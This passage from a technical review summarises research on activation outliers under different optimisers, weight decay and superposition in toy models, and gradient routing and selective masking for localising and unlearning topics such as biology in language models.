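Researchers have mostly studied outliers because outliers make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced an optimiser that calculates Adam's averages on rotated axes, and reports that it nearly eliminated the outliers. But *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trained progressively worse as rotations mixed weights from larger parts of the network, though some narrower rotations did no harm.

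Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, combined Muon with two changes to the architecture: a normalisation step with a single scale for all channels, and an extra learned matrix that spreads out the embeddings. According to the project's code page, *Outlier Safe Pre Training* (2025), switching from Adam to Muon without the other changes reduced excess kurtosis in a 1.4-billion-weight model from 1,819 to 361, which is still substantial.

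*S2D* (2026) concludes from a review of the evidence that the largest activation directions carry meaning, but that their extreme size comes mainly from optimisation. Changing the optimiser late in training seems to matter less. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four tasks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. A commenter on Caples and Neuhaus's post had expected outliers to survive a switch from Adam to SGD, because SGD does nothing to counter features that already line up with channels.

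All this concerns how activations align with the neuron axes. Rotating a model's activations removes the high kurtosis but doesn't change the angle between any two feature directions, so kurtosis doesn't measure interference. High kurtosis also doesn't show that each large channel represents one concept. An optimiser that removes outliers might make individual channels less meaningful, because it also removes the reason for features to align with those channels.

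### Weight decay as a control on superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured superposition more directly. They trained a tied ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 independent features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. The frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α made the frequencies more unequal.

One experiment varied weight decay from 1 to −1. A positive value shrinks every feature's vector, and a negative one pulls each vector's length towards 1. The lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so the researchers counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 0.5. With strong decay, the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. With small or negative values, it represented nearly all the features, in overlapping directions.

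Weight decay therefore reduced superposition, but by dropping features. The loss in this case comes mostly from the features left out:

loss ≈ (4/3) × (sum of the frequencies of the dropped features)

The factor 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. If α is 1, even a network that perfectly represents the 100 most common features misses about 31% of all feature occurrences.

When the network represents everything, the loss comes from overlap instead. The lower bound on total overlap for d directions of length one in m dimensions means that the average squared overlap is at least

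(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

When there are many more features than dimensions, the interference is close to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. For 1,000 features, it is 0.019 in 50 dimensions and 0.009 in 100, so doubling the width roughly halves it.

At the same width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss. Weight decay therefore does not reduce entanglement at equal loss in this model, because the less entangled network represents fewer features. Liu and colleagues instead suggest encouraging superposition to make small models perform better.

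With Prieto and colleagues' word lists, by contrast, weight decay strengthened the clusters of overlapping directions. This is probably because the words were correlated, whereas Liu and colleagues' features were independent. Weight decay can therefore reduce overlap with one dataset and preserve it with another.

Liu and colleagues compared their theory with four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlap between the vectors that the final layer uses to score tokens. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91, close to the predicted exponent of −1.

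This agreement supports the link between overlap and loss, but tokens are only the simplest features a language model has. The researchers also did not retrain the models with different weight decay. Real models show strong superposition under ordinary training, without the negative weight decay used in the toy experiment, and the reason is unclear.

### Features that merge by chance

The sharing that Lecomte and co-workers found in layers with enough neurons is called incidental polysemanticity. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) attributes it to starting weights that place a neuron near several concepts at once. Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) add in *SAFR* that regularisation and noise inside the network can produce it.

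Suppose training uses an L1 sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute activations. A feature of strength 1 adds 1 to this sum if it uses a single neuron, but 1.41 if it is spread equally over two. Training therefore tends to concentrate each feature on one neuron, usually the one where its random starting weight was largest.

Nothing prevents two features from starting out strongest on the same neuron. With d features and m neurons, the expected number of such pairs is

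d(d − 1) / 2m

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the expected number is about five pairs, and the chance of having none is below 1%. Reducing it to one pair would take nearly 5,000 neurons.

Training can later separate some pairs of features that share a neuron. But if two rare features have weights of opposite sign on that neuron, such as +1 and −1, the loss does little to move either one, and the sparsity penalty shrinks the small weights that could have moved one of them to an empty neuron.

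Changing the starting weights addresses the cause of this kind of sharing. More examples with the same statistics would not remove it, because the network already fits the data. Widening the layer helps only gradually, since doubling the number of neurons halves the expected number of collisions.

Polysemantic neurons can also be miscounted. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs which seem to express different concepts may contain the same word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money might be detecting the word rather than mixing two unrelated concepts.

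### Penalties on sharing

Training can discourage sharing more directly, through an extra term in the loss. The simplest such term is the L1 penalty, although it encouraged sharing in the collision example. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy model, the penalty made neurons more monosemantic, but they stayed polysemantic if it was too weak, and the task loss rose if it was too strong. Starting with negative biases gave about as many monosemantic neurons as the best penalty, with a similar or slightly lower loss.

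An L1 penalty changes which solutions have the lowest total loss, while negative starting biases change only which solution training reaches.

SAFR uses two penalties in a one-layer transformer that classifies short texts. One discourages overlap between the activations of important words, which a trained mask selects, and those of other words in the text. The other encourages overlap between the activations of words that attend strongly to each other, because this sharing may be useful.

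Chang and colleagues then ranked words by their share of a dimension, a version of Cᵢ that uses word activations instead of feature directions. They deleted the top 30% and measured how much accuracy fell. A large fall means the network gives larger shares to words that matter for the answer.

| Model | SST-2 accuracy (%) | Fall after deletion (points) | IMDB accuracy (%) | Fall after deletion (points) |
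|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 70.2 | 4.0 | 80.1 | 3.5 |
| With the mask only | 72.6 | 8.1 | 78.4 | 4.9 |
| With the mask and both penalties | 73.0 | 17.2 | 78.5 | 28.5 |

The penalties changed how the network distributes space among words. Accuracy rose on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, but fell by 1.7 points on IMDB, which has longer reviews. However, the test compares the activations of words within a text, and a single word can carry many features, so the test does not show that neurons respond to fewer unrelated concepts.

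Oursland's single-layer model includes a penalty on correlations between units. Adding the penalty reduced measured redundancy from 1,875 to 29, where 0 means that all the units are uncorrelated. This drop was expected because the penalty directly targets that measure. Uncorrelated units can still be polysemantic. For example, rotating two independent features with equal variance by 45 degrees produces two uncorrelated units that each respond to both features.

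### Varying the data and the training rule together

The digit-and-pixel experiment shows why it helps to vary data and optimiser in the same study. Singh did this by adding a second component, spread over many weak directions, to the rank-3 matrix. Muon recovered the matrix better than gradient descent when this component was small, but worse once it made up more than about 4% of the matrix's total squared size. Adam was the least accurate of the three at every component size shown.

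*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) found that the loss had lower curvature along Muon's steps than along Adam's, and that this difference grew as the training data became more imbalanced.

The architecture can also change the ranking of optimisers. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, features from SGD were more robust and transferred better than those from Adam in a convolutional network, but the reverse was true in a vision transformer.

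These three comparisons measured recovery, curvature and feature quality. Only Liu and colleagues varied both the data and a training rule while measuring superposition. Weight decay still moved their network between weak and strong superposition when they changed α, which controls the balance between common and rare features.

The benefit of superposition depended on the data. For α = 1.2, the theory predicts that doubling the width lowers the loss by about 13% under weak superposition and by half under strong superposition. With much more unequal frequencies, the loss depends on α in both cases.

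Weight decay had more influence than feature frequencies on how many features the network represented, but the experimental design favoured this result. The researchers varied weight decay widely, even using negative values, which standard training does not use. In the main experiments, they also kept an average of one in every thousand features active, so features were always rare. The earlier toy models were most likely to store features in shared dimensions when features were rare.

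## Assigning labelled topics to chosen parameters

A training rule can also depend on what each example is about. If researchers label the biology articles in a collection, they can let those articles change only a small part of the network, which should keep biology separate from everything else. The text and the architecture can stay the same, but the rule needs labels, which add information about the data that ordinary training doesn't have. These methods therefore change both the training rule and the information supplied with the data.

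### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method. In ordinary training, a forward pass produces the prediction and a backward pass calculates the gradients. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a mask that depends on the example's label. For a layer with activations a and mask m, the rule is

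output = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask doesn't affect the prediction. Where m is 0, no gradient from the example flows through the activation to the weights that produced it.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They let the digits 0 to 4 train only one half of these numbers, and 5 to 9 only the other half. They then trained a new decoder to rebuild every digit from the second half alone, to see what it contained. The average error was 0.08 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 for 0 to 4. The decoder drew all the digits from 0 to 4 as nearly the same blur.

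This split required penalties on the encoding, mainly an L1 penalty, as well as routing. Without routing or penalties, an encoder trained only on digits 5 to 9 still kept enough information to rebuild the other digits equally well, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. With the penalties but no routing, the error was 0.13 for both groups. When Cloud and colleagues split the classes of an image classifier in the same way, its accuracy fell significantly, which they attribute to routing rather than the penalty.

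In a language model with 303 million weights, the prediction of the word "California" was allowed to train only one channel of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that channel included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although their training had not been restricted in this way. Adding a single number to the channel made the model write about California.

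### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. Their main model had 254 million weights and trained on English Wikipedia, where a classifier had labelled 3.7% of the text as biology. In each block of the transformer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Each training example then falls into one of three groups:

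| Example | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Unchanged | Gradients of all other parameters set to zero | Biology parameters only |
| Random 10% of the other articles | Biology parameters set to zero | Unchanged | Other parameters only |
| Remaining 90% of the other articles | Unchanged | Unchanged | All |

The 10% sample trains the rest of the network to work without the biology parameters. After training, the researchers can permanently set those parameters to zero to remove the topic.

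The original form of gradient routing blocks the gradient at an activation. This also changes the gradients of earlier layers, and it still lets biology text update the matrices that write a block's results to the residual stream. Selective masking avoids both problems by calculating every gradient normally and then discarding those of the protected parameters.

The method harms performance, which Shilov and colleagues measure as the share of computation that an ordinary model could save and still reach the same loss. After they removed the biology parameters, the saving was 99% on biology, 38% on the neighbouring topics of medicine, chemistry and the environment, and 5% on general knowledge. The saving on biology was already 85% before removal, so the complete network had never learned the topic well. A looser version, which gave biology more neurons and let it train some shared weights,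 reduced that 85% to 30%. Removal was then slightly less thorough, with a saving of 88% on biology afterwards.

### How unlabelled text is absorbed

Routing has an advantage when some biology passages are unlabelled. If every one were labelled, researchers could leave them all out of the training data. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved region. Those features then reduce the error on related unlabelled text, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same features. They call this effect absorption.

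Shilov and colleagues tested absorption on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label and could update every parameter. After removal, the model handled Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked into the remaining parameters. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

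These figures may be somewhat low. Removing parameters can make a model assign extremely small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss without removing any more knowledge. The researchers corrected for this elsewhere in the study, but not when they measured leakage.

The gradients only partly support the absorption account. With masking switched off, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the Spanish parameters than English text did. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

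### Six models trained on the same text

Moving a topic into chosen parameters does not necessarily make its activations more distinct from those of other topics. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) measured whether it does in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models with the design and Wikipedia text of Shilov and colleagues, varying only the share of training steps that used selective masking, from 0% to 100% in 20-point increments. Ordinary training always came first. They left the biology parameters in place afterwards to compare complete networks.

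To measure separation, they averaged the final layer's activations over each test passage and scaled the result to length one. Each topic thus became a cloud of points, and they compared the clouds in three ways:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds. A lower score means more separation.
- Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into a richer space and takes the squared distance between the two averages there, so it can also detect differences in shape.
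- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random directions and measures how far the points would have to move along each one to turn one cloud into the other. If two points lie at 0 and 1 and the other two at 2 and 3, each must move by 2, so the average squared distance is 4.

Biology became more separated from the other topics on all three measures as the share of masked steps increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, leaving three models with less separation and three with more.

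The researchers also compared two groups of text that masking treated alike: general articles and articles on topics related to biology. If masking affected only biology, the distance between these two groups should have stayed constant. It grew, but a quarter to a third as much as the distance between biology and general text. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption caused this growth, since articles on medicine or chemistry contain unlabelled biology.

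The six models were trained on the same text with the same architecture and optimiser, so the text alone did not determine how far apart the topics ended up. The three measures compare topics rather than features. Adding the same large vector to the representation of every biology passage would move the topics apart without changing the angles between feature directions. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about superposition, polysemantic neurons or shared circuits.

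### Does separation make unlearning cleaner?

Machine unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, often damages related knowledge, as it did in the image generators. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), an image classifier that forgot aquarium fish also became less accurate on closely related classes. Such results suggest that entanglement causes the damage, but the experiments didn't vary how entangled the model was.

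Wybitul and colleagues did so by applying three unlearning methods to each of their six models:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, especially on words that the model predicts confidently, while lowering it on general text.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains on general text alone while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations for biology towards random directions in one layer and holds those for general text in place.

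They tried four to six settings per method, with five random seeds each, and compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The retain cost is how much the loss on general text had risen by then. The table compares the ordinary model with the most separated ones.

| Method | Retain cost of the ordinary model, relative to the most separated | Damage to topics next to biology |
|---|---|---|
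| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times as high, with overlapping error ranges | Same order, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times as high | No clear order |

The performance losses under RMU were tiny in every model, about a hundredth of those under weight divergence, so a fourfold difference matters less under RMU. The order also had an exception under RMU, where the model with 20% masked steps did about as well as the more separated group.

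This is the most direct evidence so far that lower entanglement makes unlearning cleaner. It agrees with the results on facts that shared a paragraph and on refusal training after a curriculum, but here every model was trained on the same text.

Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone, because masking may alter other properties of a model. Masking gathers knowledge of biology into a few heads and neurons, and this localisation might make that knowledge easier to damage selectively even if the clouds of activations had stayed where they were. Masking may also affect how well a model learns biology in the first place. Shilov and colleagues' fully masked network learned it poorly, and raising the loss by 0.4 may be a different task when there is less knowledge to remove. Measuring each model from its own starting loss does not fully correct for that.

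Each level of masking had only one trained model, and the seeds varied only the unlearning. The models fell into two groups, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of three networks with three others than to a smooth curve. Repeating the pretraining would show whether the exception under RMU was due to chance in a single pretraining run. The experiment measured side effects but did not test whether the biology knowledge could be restored. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, further training restored it after 50 steps in a model unlearned with RMU, compared with 350 steps after selective masking and removal.

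Entanglement can also make unlearning more thorough when the entangled facts all belong to the unwanted topic, though entanglement with other topics spreads the damage to them. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly facts were connected to one another in language models. Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more easily (average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After unlearning by gradient ascent, those facts were less likely to survive than others (−0.14 to −0.25). The paper attributes this to repeated damage, because a connected fact shares parameters with many other facts that the method is also trying to remove. With a different unlearning method, the correlation stayed positive.

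### Anchoring a concept to a direction

Labels can also determine where a concept lies in activation space, without restricting which weights learn from it. The post *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* tried this on the colour autoencoder whose colour wheel had crumpled when it was trained with a curriculum. One extra loss term pulled colours labelled "red" towards a fixed point, and another confined vivid colours to a plane. The labels were deliberately unreliable, and even pure red was labelled only half the time. The other vivid colours still formed a regular circle in the plane.

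Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, turned the idea into a more formal method. They scale every bottleneck vector z to length one and choose a direction v for red in advance, here the first axis. For examples labelled red, the loss includes a multiple of

1 − z · v

which is 0 when z points exactly along v and 1 when the two are perpendicular. A separate term, applied to all examples, discourages vectors from crowding together. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to place red on its axis in all 60 training runs.

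The axis on which red was placed also encoded cyan. When Fraser and Wielopolski permanently set the weights for that dimension to zero, the reconstruction error rose from zero to 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan. They then added terms that pushed all colours away from the dimension early in training, before the pull on red took over. In the new network, removing the dimension raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan and the other listed colours intact.

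The second network also had five bottleneck dimensions instead of four, and an extra hidden layer on each side. The extra capacity may explain part of the improvement, because the network could represent cyan elsewhere. Both results come from the most selective of the best runs, and permanent removal varied considerably in selectivity between runs. The method has not yet been applied to transformers, where concepts are harder to label and later layers might route information around an anchor.

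### Labels, topic lists and lost performance

All these methods require someone to choose which topics to separate before training, and they are not designed to separate any others. Cloud and colleagues suspect that simple attempts to give many concepts their own regions would raise the training loss, and Fraser and Wielopolski expect that many anchors could compete.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues ran the largest test of longer lists of topics in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They gave each labelled topic a small module beside the ordinary MLP blocks. Text on a topic always trains that topic's module, and it trains the shared weights with a set probability. Raising that probability improves the model's knowledge of the topic but reduces the separation. They score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of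 1 means it performs as well as the fully trained ordinary model.

In small models trained on stories, increasing the list from 4 to 20 topics left the scores at about 0.9 for topics whose module was on and 0.88 for all other text. Topics whose module was off scored between 0.65 and 0.74, rising slightly as the list grew. These scores do not necessarily mean that removal was incomplete, because models that never trained on the removed topics scored similarly in a related test, since general language skill helps with any story. A design that gave each topic its own expert, with no shared MLP, scored only 0.25 on general text.

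Routing removed topics better than filtering when some labels were missing. With labels on only half the data, an 800-million-weight model trained with routing scored 0.60 on removed topics such as virology and nuclear physics. Filtering out the labelled text left a score of 0.85, because the unlabelled half still taught the model those topics. When the labels were complete, routing only matched filtering, in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. In a further test of just two kinds of module, low-rank adapters worked as well as extra neurons under the same training rule.

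*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also applies routing to the further training of already trained models with up to 32 billion weights. None of this larger-scale work measured overlap between features. Removing a module cleanly shows that the model can work without it, but the features inside each module, or in the shared weights, may be as mixed as before.

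Topics can also overlap inherently, as "dog" and "labrador" do, and Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate capabilities that depend on the same knowledge. Assigning an article on vaccines to either of two overlapping topics puts knowledge that both need in only one topic's parameters.
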